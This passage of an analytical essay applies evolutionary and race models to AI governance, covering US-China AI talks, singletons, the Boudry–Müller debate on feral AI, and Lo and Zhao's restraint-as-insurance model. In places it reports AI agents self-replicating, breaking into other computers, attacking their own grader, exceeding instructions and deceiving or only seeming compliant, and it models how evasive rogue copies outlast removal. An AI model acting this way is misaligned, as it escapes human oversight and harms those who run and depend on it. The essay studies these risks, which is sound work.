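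States have agreed on less. In September 2026 the United States and China set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical except that Washington calls the subject "Super Intelligence". *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, published by Mint, reports that the talks are also meant for sharing good practice in testing advanced models. These arrangements do not require any developer to slow down or change a model.

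Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The most specific is that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He added that it had "nothing to do with competition". This guardrail is narrower than the limit Anthropic had asked for, because a person could approve an operation in which autonomous weapons then choose their own targets.

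The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that on the day of the meeting Trump told other Pacific leaders that his country opposed "any form of globalist regulation". He called the technology "almost completely good". In the terms of Han and colleagues' model, he was claiming that the risk is low enough for speed to benefit everyone. Much of the political disagreement is about the level of that risk, which nobody has measured.

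Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips, and Bessent argued that American laboratories need to keep their lead. Armstrong and colleagues' model partly supports this, since a leader can take more precautions when the second team is further behind. But in the model, a leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity. If chip controls widened the lead from 0.3 to 0.4 and raised enmity from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety would fall from 0.6 to 0.4. A lead also helps only if the leader uses it to take precautions.

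### When an agreement leaves somebody out

If the members of an agreement all accept the same restraint while one lineage outside it grows faster, selection among the members stops, but the outsider's share of compute rises every cycle. The table shows how many cycles pass before outsiders hold half of all compute.

| Share covered at the start | Restraint costs 1% | Restraint costs 5% | Restraint costs 20% |
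|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 219 | 43 | 10 |
| 99% | 457 | 90 | 21 |
| 99.9% | 687 | 135 | 31 |

Raising coverage from 99% to 99.9% makes the agreement last 50% longer. Reducing the disadvantage of restraint from 5% to 1% makes it last five times as long. Negotiators who can't bring in the last few developers may therefore do better to reduce that disadvantage, for instance by having members share safety methods that each would otherwise have to invent.

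Members will probably abandon the agreement before outsiders hold half the market. If they leave when outsiders reach 20%, an agreement that covers 99% of the market and puts members at a 5% disadvantage per cycle lasts 63 cycles instead of 90. Secret cheating has the same effect as staying outside, except that the other members find out later.

An agreement can work without including everyone if its members control something the outsider needs. If restraint reduces the members' growth by 5%, they only have to reduce the outsider's growth by slightly more, by refusing to sell it chips or by closing their markets to it. This works much better when the members include the chip makers and cloud companies, and when the outsider can't buy elsewhere. In the follow-up to Han and colleagues' paper, sanctions of this kind slow unsafe teams. China's own chip industry is a reason to expect that sanctions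 won't work for long between the two largest powers, although Bessent thinks that industry is many years behind.

Partial coverage may also be enough if people need the agreement only for a while. At four cycles a year, 90 cycles is more than 22 years, which might be long enough to learn how to build restrained systems that are at no disadvantage.

Neither condition helps if the first developer to reach some capability takes everything. An outsider that is 1.5 times as fast gets there in two thirds of the time, however small its initial share. The conditions also don't help against harm that one system could do by itself. In both cases, an agreement covering 99% of AI would fail because of the other 1%, whereas in an ordinary market it would hold for decades.

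### A single decision-maker

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, merging teams lowers the risk slowly at first. When $\mu$ and $e$ equal 1 and no team knows its own or any other team's capability, the chance of disaster falls from 80% with five teams to 75% with four, 67% with three and 50% with two. With one team it is zero, because that team has no rivals.

Bostrom calls the equivalent in world politics a singleton, meaning a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, or even a set of rules that enforces itself effectively everywhere. Whatever its form, it can prevent competitors from arising and decide which traits succeed. A singleton would completely answer the evolutionary argument, since it could require restraint of every lineage and no outsider could benefit from refusing.

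The obvious danger of a singleton is that nobody could remove a bad one. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that a world government would make lasting tyranny more likely, because people living under it would have no freer neighbours to compare themselves with. A developer's mistakes would also affect everyone. In the random-walk model, a single lineage has about a one in six chance of ending more than 4.5 units below its starting point after twenty cycles, while the chance that five independent lineages all do so is about one in 10,000. A singleton could reduce the drift by correcting its models against a fixed standard, but no one outside it could check whether the standard had changed.

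The race to become the single decision-maker may be as dangerous as the outcome. If developers or states believe the winner of the AI race could gain that position, winning becomes far more valuable and a rival's victory looks more like a disaster. In the race models, competitors cut the most corners under these conditions.

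## What changes when AI lineages can sustain themselves

Developers, customers and governments can influence which AI lineages grow because every lineage depends on people for chips, electricity, money and repairs. A self-sustaining lineage could obtain compute, copy itself and recover from failures without people's help. Selection would still act on it, but people would have much less influence over which traits spread.

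Copying is the ability AI systems have come closest to mastering. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, wrote in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that success rates in its self-replication tests had risen from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, though it still thought an attempt would be unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, cite academic studies in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or broke into other computers to do so.

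These results are a long way from a self-sustaining lineage. A copy on a stolen server lasts until the owner notices it, so the lineage has to keep finding new machines for as long as people keep shutting its copies down. Lo and Zhao mention that in the OpenAI evaluation whose agents targeted their own grader, about 700 of the agents also took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That is good evidence that agents can get out of a test environment, but not that they can support themselves outside one.

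### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned in *Evolvable AI*, published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS), that AI capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. They distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. Boudry and Friederich had made much the same distinction between domesticated and feral AI.

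Evolution in ecosystems has often produced harmful results, even in very simple systems. In Tierra, a simulation in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, parasites appeared, and then parasites of those parasites. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that harm doesn't require intelligence, since the rabies virus manipulates the mammals it infects.

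PNAS published Boudry's response, *Domesticated, not feral*, in July 2026. The letter condenses Boudry's longer essay in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* Müller, Steels and Szathmáry replied to the letter in the same journal. Both sides think that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous, but they disagree about how close it is and whether the breeders are likely to stay in charge.

Müller and colleagues think animal and crop breeding is a misleading precedent. Farmers selected for milk, fur or bigger corn stalks, none of which affects whether the farmer stays in control. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which a system would need to deceive or evade them. Boudry answers that people have selected chess computers for ability for decades without making them harder to control. But a chess program can only propose moves, whereas firms select AI agents for completing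 long tasks with real tools. In GPT-6.1 Astra, greater persistence came with a greater tendency to exceed its instructions.

The original developer is not the only possible breeder. Anyone can copy and modify published weights, and platforms may select for engagement or for evading filters, whatever the developer wanted. Boudry replies that thousands of farmers bred medieval crops without a central plan, and that having many breeders with different tastes makes it less likely that every lineage turns out the same. He accepts that some breeders will produce harmful systems, much as tobacco companies designed addictive cigarettes, but he attributes the harm to the companies' aims and not to blind evolution. This is a reasonable way to assign blame, but it makes less difference to value drift, because the Price equation contains only traits and growth. A lineage that grows by holding people's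 attention shifts the average whether or not anyone intended it.

The two sides' disagreement about deception is partly about what the word means. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry says that deception in biology is a false signal that benefits the deceiver's own survival or reproduction, like the markings on a moth's wings. He argues that a language model's propagation doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. It produces deceptive text because it learned from people, and laboratories that find the behaviour train against it. Müller and colleagues reply that deception gives a system leverage over people whether the behaviour came from evolution or from training, and that this leverage could help the system gain the ability to replicate.

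Boudry's claim about propagation seems too strong. OpenAI picked its flattering version of GPT-4o from several candidates because users preferred it, so a model can continue because it pleases the people who choose. Still, one release is far from the thousands of generations of blind selection that he thinks a drive for dominance would need to evolve.

Müller and colleagues also point out that developers can judge complex systems only by their outward behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures harder to find. Boudry accepts this, but repeats that breeders managed without knowing any genetics. But the scale is different, since a dog breeder's mistake affects one litter, while a fault that appears in one in ten million conversations will appear about once a day in a model that holds ten million a day.

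Müller and colleagues had asked in their PNAS paper whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals for hundreds of millions of years, while people have always controlled AI's reproduction. Müller and colleagues agreed about the virus but said he had misread the analogy. They meant that people had known the routes by which new animal diseases reach humans and could have restricted them in advance. Boudry doubts that anybody knew all the routes.

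These points reflect a disagreement about how to act under uncertainty. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle of the 1992 Rio Declaration, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry thinks the principle neglects what people lose by going without a technology, and cites the deaths from air pollution where fear of radiation held back nuclear power. He still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild, so the dispute about how close the danger is matters little for that measure.

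### Controlling reproduction

Müller and colleagues propose restricting replication, treating variants of a model as genetic material, and changing selection pressures so that they no longer favor deception. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they think people must have "absolute and complete" control over AI reproduction. Any weaker control selects for AIs that escape it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

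Regulators would need to know when to apply such controls. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest five checks: whether an agent system can create new instances, whether its prompts, memories or code persist, whether it can change them, whether anything selects among the versions, and what the system can reach through browsers or cloud services. They would forbid agents to acquire cloud computing on their own and require developers to record each variant's descent. These records would cover prompts and agent set-ups, which most rules about models miss and where selection on restraint is probably strongest.

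Defenders can eradicate a population of rogue AIs without removing every copy in each cycle, but they have to keep the growth factor of even the most evasive variant below 1. Suppose a million rogue copies each become three in every cycle, and defenders then remove 90% of them. The growth factor is 0.3, so the population collapses. Now suppose that one of the million copies is better at hiding, and that defenders remove only half of its descendants in each cycle. That variant has a growth factor of 1.5. By the ninth cycle only about 60 copies remain, but most of them are the hiding variant, and the population grows from then on. If defenders had removed 70% of the hiding copies in each cycle, those would have died out too. This requirement is demanding, and a sharp fall in total numbers doesn't prove that defenders have met it.

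If AI did go feral, Boudry expects a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with docile AI systems hunting the feral ones. He is reassured that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. But parasites need their hosts, and usually become scarce when their hosts do. A self-sustaining lineage wouldn't depend on people, so this limit wouldn't apply to it.

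### Restraint as insurance

Lo and Zhao's model of coexistence shows how much protection comes from AI's dependence on people. In the model, unrestrained AI instances use all their resources to multiply, while restrained instances use a share $c$ of theirs on a service to people, such as public health work. Lo and Zhao call the restrained instances "aligned". Helping people is broader than staying within limits, but the calculation includes only the growth these instances give up. In each cycle, a failure of shared weights, hardware or power hits every instance of a lineage at once with probability $p$. People then repair instances, preferring those that have helped them.

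Take the case most favourable to restraint, in which people never mistake one kind of instance for the other and no lineage can repair itself. Let $f$ be the restrained share of a lineage, $m$ the growth factor of an unrestrained instance in a normal cycle, and $h$ the number of instances that people restore for each restrained one after a failure. The lineage's growth factor is $m(1-cf)$ in a normal cycle and $hf$ in a cycle with a failure. Growth multiplies over time, so the winner in the long run is the lineage with the highest average logarithm of growth:

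$$p\log(hf) + (1-p)\log\big(m(1-cf)\big)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $f$ to zero gives

$$\frac{p}{f} = \frac{(1-p)\,c}{1-cf}, \qquad f = \frac{p}{c}$$

If failures occur in 2% of cycles and restraint reduces growth by 10%, selection favours lineages with a restrained share of 20%. The table compares five lineages over 50 cycles that include one failure, with $h$ equal to 1.

| Restrained share | Left after the failure | Growth kept over 49 normal cycles | Final size, relative to the largest |
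|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | nothing | 100% | 0 |
| 10% | 10% | 61% | 0.82 |
| 20% | 20% | 37% | 1 |
| 40% | 40% | 14% | 0.73 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.6% | 0.08 |

Restraint here acts as insurance for the lineage. A fifth of the instances each give up a tenth of their growth, which lowers the lineage's growth by 2% per normal cycle, equal to the probability of failure. Even with perfect judges, only a fifth of the instances therefore fulfill Butler's hope that machines would be kind because they need people.

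The answer also depends on cycle length. Suppose developers replace models every week instead of every three months, failures happen as often per year as before, and restraint is still a 10% disadvantage per cycle. Then $p$ falls to about 0.15%, and the favoured share falls from 20% to 1.5%.

People's mistakes weaken the incentive for restraint, because unrestrained instances then get repairs too. With the same figures, selection favours restraint only if people judge correctly more than about 86% of the time. Rewarding restraint every cycle, as customers might, is a much stronger incentive than repairing instances once in fifty cycles. If people judge perfectly and give restrained instances extra growth worth 10% of the normal amount, the reward offsets all the growth lost to restraint, and selection favours full restraint. At 90% accuracy, the reward has to be 12.5% to have the same effect.

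### How dependence disappears

If a lineage can restore some of its own instances after a failure, it needs less insurance from people. Let $a$ be the number that it can restore per instance without help. With perfect judgement the favoured share becomes

$$f = \frac{p}{c} - (1-p)\frac{a}{h}$$

In the example, restraint falls to about 10% when self-repair is a tenth of human repair capacity, and to zero at about a fifth. A lineage can therefore have no incentive to help people even while it relies on them for most of its recovery.

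The formula assumes that copies of one model choose independently, so that a lineage can mix the two behaviours. But copies share the same weights and might well act alike. Lo and Zhao show that if they do, selection favours either full restraint or none. With the figures in the example, selection favours full restraint only while self-repair is below about 0.6% of human capacity.

Lineages may also give up growth to become self-reliant. In the example, with $h$ equal to 1, each unit of growth spent on restraint secures ten units of repair after a failure. Selection favours restraint as long as a unit spent on the lineage's own repair systems secures fewer than ten. Once it secures more, the favoured type still gives up 2% of its growth as insurance, but spends all of it on self-repair. Repair technology could therefore improve steadily for years without affecting restraint, then abruptly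 remove the whole incentive for it.

Growth in AI numbers can have the same effect without any new technology, because more instances have to share the same human repair crews. Suppose self-repair starts at 1% of what people can do for each instance. Once AI numbers have grown about twentyfold, human help per instance has fallen to about a twentieth of its original level, so self-repair reaches the critical level of one fifth of human help. At 50% growth per cycle, this takes eight cycles. This effect applies only to repairs that use up labour or hardware, because one software patch can serve any number of copies.

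Whether a lineage loses restraint permanently depends on how well it can restore itself without human help. In Lo and Zhao's examples, failures occur in one cycle out of 20, and the number of unrestrained instances grows by 50% in each of the others. A lineage that can restore half of its instances eventually loses restraint permanently. If it can restore only three instances in ten thousand, failures keep reducing its numbers, human help per instance recovers, and restraint returns each time.

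### Who does the judging

Judging AI systems takes effort, and people who don't make that effort still benefit from restrained AI. Lo and Zhao divide people into judges, who make the effort, and others, who help AI systems indiscriminately. In their example, restraint survives only if at least 71% of people are judges, even if judges never make mistakes. When everybody shares the benefits equally, judging is a public good and dies out however common it was at the start. When judges keep part of the benefit for themselves, judging can sustain itself if the share of judges is above a critical level, because more judging produces more restraint and so a larger private benefit. Below that level, judging disappears.

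In the model, judging is a heritable trait that spreads or vanishes over human generations of 25 to 30 years, which is hard to take literally. The free riding is realistic, though, and could happen much faster among firms, since a company that leaves others to vet AI systems saves money immediately. Governments usually solve such problems by funding the work with taxes, as Britain does with its AI Security Institute. That works only as long as a government wants to do it and can still act on the results.

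### After human control ends

Developers can make restraint the fastest-growing behaviour by penalising its absence, at least within the range of penalties that doesn't reward systems for merely looking compliant. Lo and Zhao ask what happens to this restraint when the penalties stop. If people then help all systems alike, and restraint carries a 5% growth disadvantage per cycle, a fully restrained type falls to 8% of its initial relative size after 50 cycles, as calculated earlier. At six months a cycle, that takes 25 years.

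Once AI lineages can sustain themselves, the least restrained type still present ends up with nearly all the compute. Earlier control would have a lasting effect if it had eliminated every unrestrained type and no new ones arose, but drift keeps producing them. People could start favouring restrained systems later, but those systems would have to recover from whatever share they had left.

The decline can be very slow. In simulations of three populations that people go on helping selectively, the average restrained share is still at least 87% after 50 cycles, although it is falling toward 48%, 38% and 20%. In the last population, people would eventually die out if their survival required a share of one third, but the systems would look reassuring for a generation. A reader of Boudry's essay made a similar point about feral dogs, which still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people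 than bite them, because they descend from domestic animals. Inherited restraint would give people time to respond, provided they didn't mistake it for a stable state. But if penalties had instead selected for systems that only look compliant, their conduct would change as soon as the checks stopped.

### Whether people and AI can coexist

Some restraint may survive selection and still be too little for people. In Lo and Zhao's model, restrained instances raise the growth of the human population, unrestrained ones lower it, and both effects become stronger as AI becomes more abundant. Let $b$ be the benefit of one restrained instance and $d$ the harm of one unrestrained instance. If AI's influence can grow without limit, people survive in the long run only when $fb$ exceeds $(1-f)d$, or

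$$f > \frac{d}{b+d}$$

If a restrained instance does as much good as an unrestrained one does harm, at least half of all instances have to be restrained. A share of 20% is enough only if a restrained instance does more than four times as much good as an unrestrained one does harm.

This condition applies to AI that can outgrow the human population without help. When AI can't repair itself at all, the human population in the model never dies out, whatever share of AI is restrained. As the human population falls, people make fewer repairs, so each failure reduces the AI population more. The harm then shrinks and the human population recovers. This is the protection Boudry sees in parasites and hosts, and it doesn't depend on AI systems being well behaved.

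Self-repair removes the protection and makes the outcome depend heavily on chance. In one set of 1,000 simulations, people and AI always started in the same state, and only the timing of failures differed. A larger human population could do more repairs, which increased restraint, while growth in AI increased the harm from its unrestrained majority. Within ten human generations, restraint had reached a safe level in 52% of runs. In one of these runs, AI suffered five failures in the first human generation, compared with only one in a run where people died out. Early failures helped people by slowing AI's growth while the human population was still rising.

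Lo and Zhao also sampled 400,000 combinations of values for the model's unknown quantities, assuming that AI couldn't repair itself. Restraint reached the level people need in 2.4% of them. When people also rewarded restrained systems with 20% extra growth in normal cycles, the figure rose to 36%. These percentages are shares of the sampled combinations, not probabilities of survival. Nobody has a record of the kind of failure that $p$ describes, so its range is illustrative, as are the ranges for the other quantities.

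Lo and Zhao acknowledge several further limits. They assume AI's effect on the size of the human population rather than deriving it from a model of work, prices or production. Most of their results assume that AI behaviour adjusts immediately to whatever grows fastest, although their simulations show that this can take many human generations. In reality, companies and governments also influence selection through collective decisions. Their AI systems don't plan, whereas a more capable system might anticipate what people reward and adapt to it, or try to influence the institutions that judge it.

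### Institutions that need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues more broadly that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people to function. A government that relies on its citizens' work, taxes and military service has a practical reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content, and citizens can force it to listen by withholding these things. If AI supplied the labour, revenue and defence, that reason would weaken and citizens would have less to withhold.

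This could happen without any AI system breaking a rule. Suppose every lineage were as restrained as Alder's, and companies and ministries replaced their staff with such systems because they were cheaper and did the work well. People would lose some influence with each replacement, even though the systems did exactly what their owners asked. So the restraint of AI systems protects people in general only if those who give the instructions still have reasons to care about everyone else.

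Lo and Zhao have a small model of a related problem. People can keep the ability to manage without AI, which lowers their growth by a share $c_H$ in normal times but saves them when AI fails. If AI fails with probability $p_H$ in each human generation, selection favours a share $p_H/c_H$ of people staying independent, the same formula as for restraint. In their example, independence lowers growth by 30%, and 40% of people must be independent for people to be able to enforce restraint on AI. With 50 AI cycles in a human generation and AI failing in 1% of cycles, selection favours independence for everybody. If AI fails in only 0.2% of cycles, the favoured share is about 32%, which is too low to enforce restraint. More reliable AI therefore leaves people less able to control it. Lo and Zhao conclude that institutions may have to preserve more independence than individuals would choose.
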